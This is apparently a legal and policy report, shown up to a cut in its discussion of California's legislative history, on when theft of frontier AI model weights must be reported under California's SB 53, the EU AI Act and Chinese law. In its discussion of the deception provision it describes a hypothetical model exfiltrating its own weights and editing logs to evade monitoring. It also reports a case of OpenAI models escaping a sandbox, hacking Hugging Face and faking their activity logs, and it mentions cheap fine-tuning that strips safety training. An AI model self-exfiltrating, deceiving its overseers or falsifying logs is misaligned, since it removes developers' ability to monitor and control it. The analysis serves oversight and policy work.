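# When theft of frontier AI model weights must be reported in the European Union, California and China

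## Model weights, the ways they can be taken, and how a reporting duty works

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. They are stored in one or more files that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models (the most capable models of their day) private and sell access over the internet. If somebody copies the files without permission, the developer loses control of the model, and the people the copy might later harm have no way of knowing about the theft.

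California, the European Union and China each have rules that may require a developer to report the theft of model weights to a public authority. Under some of these rules, the loss of the weights can be enough to trigger the duty, while others require a report only after someone has been harmed.

### What a copy gives its holder

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted during training, that helps determine how inputs become outputs. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, uses the term in the same broad way. It explains that a thief would want the weights more than any other part of the system because making them takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and a good deal of research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

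A thief who has the weights does not need to train the model, but needs two other things to use it. The first is computing power for inference, which means running a trained model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The second is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and says it may be possible to infer it from them. The price estimates are a few years old, and the thief must still own or rent machines that can handle a file terabytes in size. Even so, running a stolen model costs far less than training one.

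Weights also differ from the know-how behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe weights as a discrete digital object that a company can hold on a few secured servers, whereas research insights lie scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That makes weights a fairly convenient object for a law to name, since there is a fact of the matter about whether the file left the building. (Whoever holds the weights can also learn some of the research that went into them, so the theft of one is partly a theft of the other.)

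CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what, but has none of these powers over a file on somebody else's computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when developers publish weights on purpose, hosting sites can later remove the download page, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file keeps it. A stolen copy, unlike a published one, may at first sit with a single group. Its spread might therefore be containable for a while, but only if someone able to contain it knows about the theft. A report can start a search for the thief and warn likely targets, though it cannot bring the weights back.

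Paying users send requests to the developer's servers and have no access to the weights themselves. This lets the developer filter content and enforce its rules at every point of access, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The developer can also close the account of a customer who tries to build a weapon. If a thief runs a private copy, the developer has no account to close and cannot monitor how the model is used.

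The model's own refusals offer little further protection. Safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests by adjusting its weights, and whoever holds the weights can adjust them again. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. In another, roughly a hundred examples were enough to do similar damage. Llama 2 is several generations old, but the UK institute found that people needed only minutes and dozens of examples to undo even fine-tuning methods meant to resist tampering.

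Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold, so paying customers can sometimes do this too, though the developer can monitor such a service and shut it down. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a safeguard that survives theft better, because the model never learns the material. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners found such filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training.

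How much a thief gains also depends on which models are available for free. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, allows that a state might pay over $100 million for stolen weights but doubts that they would hold much value if open models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at under a year. Banerjee's argument seems right about price but is less comforting about safety, because it implies that a thief has reason to use the model soon, so a late report may be of very little use.

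### Six events that a law may treat differently

"Theft" loosely covers several different events. Security specialists call moving or copying data out of secure storage without authority "exfiltration", but not every event below involves it.

| Event | Who or what reaches the weights | Does a copy leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | Criminals or a foreign state with no legitimate access | Yes |
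| Theft by an insider | An employee or contractor who works on the developer's systems | Yes |
| Accidental leak | Nobody hostile at first; a mistake exposes the file | Yes |
| Self-exfiltration | The model itself, sending out its own weights | Yes |
| Access without copying | An intruder who reads or alters the weights in place | No |
| Failed attempt | An intruder whom the defences stop in time | No |

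Outsiders and insiders leave different traces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an outsider who has taken over the server that runs the model and must then send the whole file out through its network connection. An insider might instead carry the file out on a USB drive. The two kinds of theft may also fall under different legal terms. An insider often has permission to open the file, so a rule against unauthorised copying fits insider theft better than a rule against unauthorised access. Outsiders can also collude with staff, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts such outsiders as part of the insider problem.

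An accidental leak may involve no crime to report, but the leaked copy is as hard to recover as a stolen one. Two European texts classify such leaks differently. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists accidental leakage alongside unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, places it under "insider threats", together with self-exfiltration. The distinction between leaks and theft has some practical importance because RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known confirmed theft as of December 2025.

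In self-exfiltration, no person steals the weights, so a statute that refers to an unauthorised person might not cover it. It may fit better under a heading such as loss of control.

Definitions matter most when an intruder accesses the weights without copying them. The European Commission's chapter defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so merely reaching the weights would count, although the ordinary meaning requires that something leave. The wider definition is practical because a developer that finds an intruder near the file may be unable to prove that no copy went out.

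Safety engineers call failed attempts near misses. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The table excludes distillation, which news reports sometimes describe as theft. The person doing it sends a large number of prompts to a model, collects the answers and trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate them. The second model may keep much of the first one's performance, but it has its own weights, which its maker had to pay to train, and the original weights are never copied. Distillation may breach a developer's terms of service or break other laws, but a duty to report stolen weights does not cover it.

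### The five parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty obliges a company to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, asks lawmakers to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file it, and who receives it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides the duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and argues that nobody can enforce a duty in practice if any of these is missing. For stolen weights, the useful questions are who is covered, what event triggers the duty, what starts the reporting period, who receives the report, and what happens to a company that fails to report.

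Reporting duties usually apply to the company that trained the model, often only above a set threshold of computing power. But the weights may be stored on a cloud company's servers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build on the model. If a law binds only the developer, reporting depends partly on what these other companies choose to tell the developer or have agreed by contract to share.

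A reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March, an alarm alerts the developer on 10 March, and investigators confirm the theft on 30 March. A ten-day period ends on 11 March if it starts at the theft, 20 March if it starts when the developer first becomes aware, and 9 April if it starts at confirmation. Counting from the theft would often make the deadline impossible to meet, while counting from confirmation rewards a slow investigation.

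The response to a report depends on which authority receives it. A police force can pursue the thief, a cybersecurity agency can warn hospitals and power companies, and an AI regulator may best understand what the stolen model can do. Unless the recipient passes the report on, an authority that could have acted may never see it.

Reporting a theft is embarrassing, and a company that keeps quiet may never be exposed, since the thief has no reason to announce it. The penalty for not reporting therefore has to be large enough to deter a company that has a fairly good chance of not being caught. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example of a complete reporting duty, with a 72-hour deadline, a named authority and fines for failing to notify. Few AI laws are this complete. Among the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*,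 which leaves out the United States and China, only three provisions state both a specific deadline and a consequence. The AI Act's duty for the most powerful models is not one of them, because it carries fines but requires reports only "without undue delay".

### Event triggers and harm triggers

An event trigger requires an event to be reported even if it has caused no harm. A harm trigger includes a harm condition, meaning that the event must be reported only if it has already caused death, injury or other listed damage.

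Suppose that, after the same theft, somebody uses the copied model in September to help shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under an event trigger with a deadline of ten days from first awareness, the developer must report the theft to the authority by 20 March, almost six months before the death. Under a harm trigger, the duty to report arises only in September, and only if somebody connects the attack to the stolen copy. The developer is badly placed to make that connection because it can no longer observe the model. A harm trigger therefore delays the report and may also prevent it.

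The choice of which event counts as the incident also changes what counts as a near miss. A blocked break-in is a near miss if the incident is the theft, but if the incident is a resulting death, even a successful theft is only a near miss until someone dies.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues place the EU AI Act among those that rely on realised harm, along with the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Broader definitions, such as that of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also include "near harm" events.

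Harm triggers have some advantages. Deaths and injuries are easier to identify than risks, and a rule that covered every suspicious login would give the authority too many reports to handle. Harm triggers also suit ordinary product failures reasonably well. When a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the harm may follow soon after, and the developer may have a record of the conversation. When weights are stolen, the theft and the harm can be months apart and involve different people. An event trigger can also limit the number of reports if it covers completed copying but not failed attempts.

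### The three regimes

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its provision on stolen weights applies only if the theft results in harm.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its most strictly regulated class of such models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines serious incidents by a list of harms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, names the exfiltration of weights and sets a deadline for reporting it.

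In China, any duty to report stolen weights comes from general rules on cybersecurity and data. These include the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Reporting Measures), in force since 1 November 2025, under which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates reports. Whether a developer must report a theft depends on the incident's severity grade. Under data law, it also depends on whether the weights are "important" or "core" data, which the law defines by the damage a leak could do to the state, the economy or the public.

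## California: theft is reportable once it results in death or injury

SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, explicitly mentions stolen model weights, but a developer must report a theft to the state only once it results in death or injury. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. Under that text, a theft that has hurt nobody might still be reportable in a few cases, but only if an AI model stole the weights.

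### Which developers and models the Act covers

The reporting duty falls on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning or other material changes count towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by building on an older model. The definition does not depend on the company's location or on whether it has released the model.

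The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out some thefts. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and a thief copies a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the weights) after 8 × 10^25. The company already counts as a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold, but the stolen checkpoint is arguably not yet a frontier model because its training has not passed 10^26 operations. Smaller models that a company sells alongside its flagship can also fall below the threshold. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving such models.

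A cloud company that only stores another firm's weights has not trained a model, so it has no duty under the Act, even if its staff are the first to notice the theft.

The Act also defines "large frontier developers" as those whose annual gross revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face fines or must publish how they protect their weights.

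### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events.

| Incident | What happens | Harm condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
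| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The weights provision applies to theft by outsiders and insiders, and to access without copying. Its wording does not mention a person, so it also fits a model that sends out its own weights. Accidental leaks are less clear. An employee who carelessly exposes the file has not exactly exfiltrated it, but strangers who then download it have probably gained unauthorised access. A failed break-in is not covered unless the intruder reached the weights.

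Under California's weights provision, theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The phrase "that results in death or bodily injury" follows the words "model weights", which are the shared object of access, modification and exfiltration, so the condition applies to all three. One person's minor injury would be enough. Financial harm does not count, so the provision would not apply if a thief used a stolen model to trick people out of their savings and nobody was physically hurt.

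The omission of financial harm looks deliberate. In the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, the legislature defined "critical safety incident" a second time and added "damage to, or loss of, property" to the harms that count when weights are stolen. (It could be a drafting slip, but a court would have to work with the words as they stand.)

The phrase "results in death or bodily injury" is fairly clear, which weakens the argument for reading the Act to cover thefts that have not yet caused death or injury. That argument relies on the Act's opening findings, which describe timely reporting as essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and on its direction that courts interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A stolen frontier model is surely an emerging risk, but liberal interpretation helps mainly where the wording is unclear.

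The loss-of-control provision also requires death or injury, so it does not make a theft reportable if nobody has been hurt. The remaining provisions to consider cover catastrophe and deception.

### Whether a theft could itself be a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk combines a test of scale with a test of conduct. The test of scale requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

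On conduct, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An ordinary theft by a person fails the conduct test because only the thief acts. Nor does the stolen model count as having evaded its developer's control, because the definition requires the model itself to do the evading. The thief's later use of the model could meet the test, for example if the model helped to make a biological weapon. But if the thief closely supervised the model during a hacking campaign, even a very costly attack might fall outside the definition, because the model was under human oversight.

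If a model copies out its own weights, that could be a reportable catastrophe on the day it happens, even if nobody is hurt. The conduct test seems to be met, because the same act by an employee would probably be theft and the model would also be evading its developer's control. The remaining test is whether anybody has lost more than $1 billion in property. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", which plausibly includes model weights and the trade secrets in them.

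This reading is possible but would probably fail in most cases. After the copying, the developer still has its weights but has lost exclusive possession of them. That loss could be enormous if the copy reached competitors, but it might have cost the developer nothing yet if the copy sat unused on a rented server.

The $1 billion threshold is also hard to reach. RAND cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, about a fifth of that sum. Newer models may cost more, and a developer could add lost future sales. It could not add a fall in its share price, because the Act excludes the loss of value of equity. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly lists this exclusion among the limits on what counts as catastrophic risk. The developer would also value the loss itself, and it has little reason to declare a billion-dollar loss that would require it to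 report the theft.

The same reasoning applies if a model breaks into another company and copies that company's weights. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the theft could pertain to both the model that carried it out and the model whose weights were copied. If the loss passed $1 billion, both companies might therefore have to report it.

### When a model deceives its developer

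The deception provision is more likely to cover self-exfiltration, because it requires no injury or property loss. Suppose a model working on a developer's internal software splits its weights into small pieces, sends them out disguised as routine traffic and edits the activity logs to hide the transfer. It has used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring. If nobody was testing it for this behaviour, the developer must then decide whether the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

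For a highly capable model, the answer is probably yes. A copy running outside the developer's control has already done one of the things listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer can no longer shut it down. For a weaker model, a developer could argue that the copy poses no realistic threat of killing more than 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage. The Act leaves that initial judgment to the developer.

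A model that sent out its weights openly, over a connection nobody had thought to block, might not have deceived anyone, in which case the provision would not apply. The provision also does not cover human deception, so if an employee falsifies the same logs and takes the same file, the theft is not reportable until it results in death or injury. This difference makes more sense if the legislature wanted evidence of models misbehaving and regarded ordinary theft as a matter for the police than if it wanted to warn the public about dangerous copies, since a criminal's copy may be just as dangerous as one a model made.

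The provision excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The breadth of that exclusion mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the Act did not require a report because it expressly excludes this kind of evaluation and because nobody had died, been injured or suffered catastrophic harm.

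State officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The evaluation exclusion is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. LawAI, a research institute, describes the escape and the break-in as seemingly done without express human instruction. Snow also testified before late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts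 of their own activity logs, which looks a good deal like using deception to subvert monitoring. It is debatable whether this also demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face case shows how the state might treat a weight theft, although it did not involve one. A developer whose model copied its own weights out during a hacking test could cite Snow's testimony and decide that it had nothing to report.

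### Fifteen days, or twenty-four hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not define discovery, so for self-exfiltration with deception, the 15 days could start with the first alarm or at the end of the investigation. In the earlier example, where an alarm sounds on 10 March and investigators confirm the theft on 30 March, the deadline would be 25 March or 14 April.

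When a person has stolen the weights, neither date matters. The reportable incident is a theft that resulted in death or injury, so the period cannot start until the developer knows about both the theft and the harm. Suppose a patient dies in the September attack on the hospital, and on 20 November police trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer. The developer's report is then due on 5 December, almost nine months after the first alarm.

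A shorter deadline applies if the developer finds that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure somebody imminently. The developer then has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force or public safety agency and need not be Cal OES. At first sight this looks like the rule for a dangerous theft that has not yet hurt anyone. But it applies only to a *critical safety incident*, and a theft by a person does not become one until it has caused death or injury. If a developer learns on Monday that thieves plan to use its stolen model against a hospital on Friday, the wording of SB 53 does not oblige it to warn anyone. (Other laws might, and a responsible company would presumably call the police anyway.)

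The 24-hour rule about imminent death has a purpose even if theft is reportable only after somebody has been killed or injured. A deceptive model can pose an imminent danger before it injures anybody, and a thief who has hurt one person may be about to hurt others. A court would therefore have little reason to extend the rule to thefts that have hurt nobody, even if a lawyer argued that it makes little sense otherwise.

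### How a developer would learn of an injury

Even after an injury, the developer has to connect it to the stolen weights, and SB 53 does not explain what "results in" means. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the act, which is difficult to answer about software. For example, if a criminal used a stolen model to plan an attack but could have planned it with a free one, it is unclear whether the injury resulted from the theft. The definition of catastrophic risk uses the looser phrase "materially contribute", so a developer could argue that the weights provision requires a closer connection.

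The facts may be harder to establish than the law. Someone would have to work out that the attacker used AI, that the model was this one, and that the attacker ran a stolen copy rather than using an ordinary paid account. The developer cannot observe the copy, so the company would most likely find out only if police seized the thief's machines, recognised the file and called.

Investigators at the hospital may have no reason to look for a stolen model. The developer knows about the theft, but SB 53 does not require it to report theft alone. A developer that does not investigate what happened to its weights is also less likely to "discover" anything, and the Act has no express rule that the reporting period starts when the developer should have known.

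Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, so a hospital could in principle report one to Cal OES itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What developers must disclose about weight security

Some duties apply before any theft. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including the cybersecurity practices that protect its "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the product, so the requirement probably covers a model that the public can use online but cannot download.

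SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and lets the developer choose its own practices. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A sudden rewrite of the security chapter might hint at a theft, but would reveal little if it were redacted.

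A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so if it promised there to notify the state of any weight theft, harmful or not, it would have to keep that promise until it published a revision. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that publicly described its weights as secure after they had been stolen could be in breach, though it could avoid this by making no statement.

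Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries might mention a model's attempts to get around oversight, which would be early evidence of possible self-exfiltration. But theft by an outsider is not a risk of internal use, and the Act does not require the summaries to list security breaches.

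Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In a September 2026 dispute, for example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group could make that accusation because the assessments were supposed to be public, but an unreported theft would not leave a missing public document for a watchdog to notice.

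### What Cal OES receives, and the penalty for silence

Developers and members of the public submit incident reports through a confidential online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large developers also use it to submit their summaries on internal use. SB 53 specifies four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list does not include what the stolen model can do or where the copy may have gone, although a developer could put both in the description and can amend the report later.

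A developer could voluntarily report a theft that caused no death or injury, but the reporting mechanism is not well suited to this. The developer would have to explain why the incident qualifies when, under the Act's wording, it does not. The Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. A voluntary report of something else might not get that protection, though other exemptions could apply, so a company worried about publicity would have a reason not to report.

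Cal OES may send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not require it to warn likely victims. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is at least as strict as California's. Developers that chose to follow that rule could then comply without reporting to the state.

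The public will learn much less. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 gives the public no official count before then, so an absence of news about reported thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was unsure at the August hearing whether any company was complying with the law.

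A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That seems too small to persuade a company to report a theft it expects to stay secret. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the Act's penalty section.

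### Changes proposed in 2026

California passed two AI laws in September 2026, but neither changed these rules. The laws concern independent audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the audit law adds a new chapter to the Government Code, whereas SB 53's reporting rules are in the Business and Professions Code.

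The Hugging Face hack prompted most of the pressure to amend the reporting rules. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That could include a model stealing a rival's weights, but it would not include theft of OpenAI's own weights by a person.

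On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Such a broad category could cover self-exfiltration without requiring proof of deception. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concluded that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents.

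The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting among them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before 7 December. After the announcement, the campaign group AI Special Session was still urging Newsom to call the legislature into a special session.

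For stolen weights, the shorter deadline would matter less than the definition. If legislators kept the requirement of death or bodily injury, a developer would still have no duty to report a theft until it learned that the theft had killed or injured someone, and would then have 48 hours to report it.

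## How California's harm condition was written, and what other American laws chose

The version of SB 53 that California legislators debated in July 2025 would have made many weight thefts reportable before anyone was hurt. So would SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Legislators added the words "that results in death or bodily injury" to SB 53 only on 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

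### SB 1047 and its 72-hour deadline

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its list of "artificial intelligence safety incidents" included the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. This wording covered accidental leaks ("inadvertent release") and self-exfiltration ("escape"), which are both less clear under SB 53.

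A theft had to be reported only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack, or something comparably grave. Nobody had to have been hurt. A hostile government's theft of a leading model would presumably have met this condition, but an engineer opening the file without permission and closing it again probably would not have.

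The developer had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. In the running example, the report would have been due on 13 March if the first alarm justified that belief, and on 2 April at the latest.

In *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In the parts of his veto message that the committee later reprinted, he did not object to reporting stolen weights, and he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

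### The July 2025 draft

After the veto, Newsom convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener worked some of their recommendations into SB 53. The committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces the draft in full. The draft uses the same phrase as the enacted law, "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, but without the harm condition. Any theft would have had to be reported to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovery.

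The draft was therefore broader than SB 1047, which had a risk test, but the draft gave developers five times as long to report. It also referred to "foundation" models, where the enacted law says "frontier" models. A covered developer would have had to report the theft of a smaller general-purpose model that it sold alongside its flagship, and probably that of a half-trained checkpoint.

The committee's July text, including the amendments Wiener had just accepted, differs from the September text as follows.

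| Incident | Condition in July | Condition from September |
|---|---|---|
| Weights accessed, modified or exfiltrated | None | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic risk materialises | Harm | Harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer | None | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first crosses a danger threshold set by its developer | None | No longer an incident |

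In July the loss-of-control provision already had a harm condition and the weights provision did not, so the drafters probably had not just forgotten to require harm from a theft. The weights provision also does not mention financial harm. That looks more like a choice than an oversight, because the table shows that legislators deleted property damage from the loss-of-control provision in September.

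The July analysis also explains the origin of the enacted law's puzzling 24-hour warning, which cannot apply to a theft by a person until somebody has been hurt. The committee noticed that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, allowed only 72 hours for reports. It asked whether prompt reporting was necessary for an effective response, and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to deal with an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add a duty to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

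At that point a theft that had caused no harm was still a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour rule made sense for stolen weights. A developer that learned on Monday of a plan to use its stolen model against a hospital on Friday would have had until Tuesday to warn someone. The September amendment changed the definition of an incident but left in place the 24-hour rule that depended on it. Nobody seems to have commented on the effect at the time.

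### The September amendment and the reasons given for it

The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill. One was to limit some kinds of critical safety incident to cases in which harm had occurred. The committee gave only a general reason for the whole list, "to address opposition concerns". The list also includes cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing independent audits. A separate analysis for the Assembly floor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the item about harm without giving a reason.

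The committee held a hearing the same day, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) has the transcript. Wiener told members that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's staff and others. Wiener went through many of the changes one by one, but no one mentioned the weights provision. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

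It is therefore unclear who asked for the condition. The main industry coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, had complained in July about "vague triggers", inflexible deadlines and having to report incidents at other companies that build on a developer's model. These complaints were about incident reporting in general and did not include a request that developers be required to report a theft only after it had injured someone, although the coalition or the governor's staff may have made that request in private.

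The committee did not revise all of its commentary to match the new definition. In July it wrote that the reporting system would ensure that "potential harms are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". The same sentence appears in the September analysis, although by then the system covered a stolen model only after it had hurt somebody. Both analyses also state that SB 53 and the RAISE Act "similarly define" critical incidents, which was roughly true of stolen weights in July but wrong in September. Legislators who relied on the September analysis would have seen the new wording but no explanation of how it affected early warning.

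### The case for requiring harm

Because nobody defended the condition on the record, its defenders have to borrow arguments from disputes about other parts of the bill.

One such argument is that a harm condition prevents trivial reports. "Unauthorized access" is broad, and under the July draft a developer might have had to report an employee who opened a file after their permission had expired. The industry coalition came fairly close to this argument when it objected to vague triggers and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, but neither the coalition nor the committee applied the point to weights.

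The worry is reasonable, but requiring an injury is a drastic response. Legislators could have limited the duty to completed copying, or borrowed SB 1047's test of increased risk. Wiener told the hearing that only "a limited number of labs" train models this large, so there would probably have been few reports anyway. The floor analysis estimated Cal OES's ongoing costs for the whole scheme, including reviewing incident reports, at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year.

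Collecting theft reports could also create a security risk. A report could describe how the thief got in, so a state office that held such reports would itself be worth attacking. In September the coalition warned that Cal OES would need to protect the regular summaries it received about risks from internal use of models against "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". In July it had objected to publishing details of how developers protect their weights, which it compared to a bank putting the position of its cameras online. Extending these concerns to confidential theft reports is this report's inference, and none of these groups drew it.

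It is not a very strong inference either. None of the four items that a report must contain is an account of how the thief got in, so a developer could leave out the weakness that the thief exploited. Nor does a harm condition keep sensitive details away from the state for good. If a stolen model kills someone, the developer must send Cal OES the same kind of report, only later. (By then the company may have repaired the weakness, which is a real advantage of delay, but it could also repair it within 15 days.)

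A defender could also argue that theft is a matter for cybersecurity law. Cal OES took a similar view of the Hugging Face hack, but almost a year after the amendment, so this shows how the office reads the Act, not why legislators changed it. The argument also works only if, under some other law, an authority that understands what the model can do would learn that its weights had been stolen.

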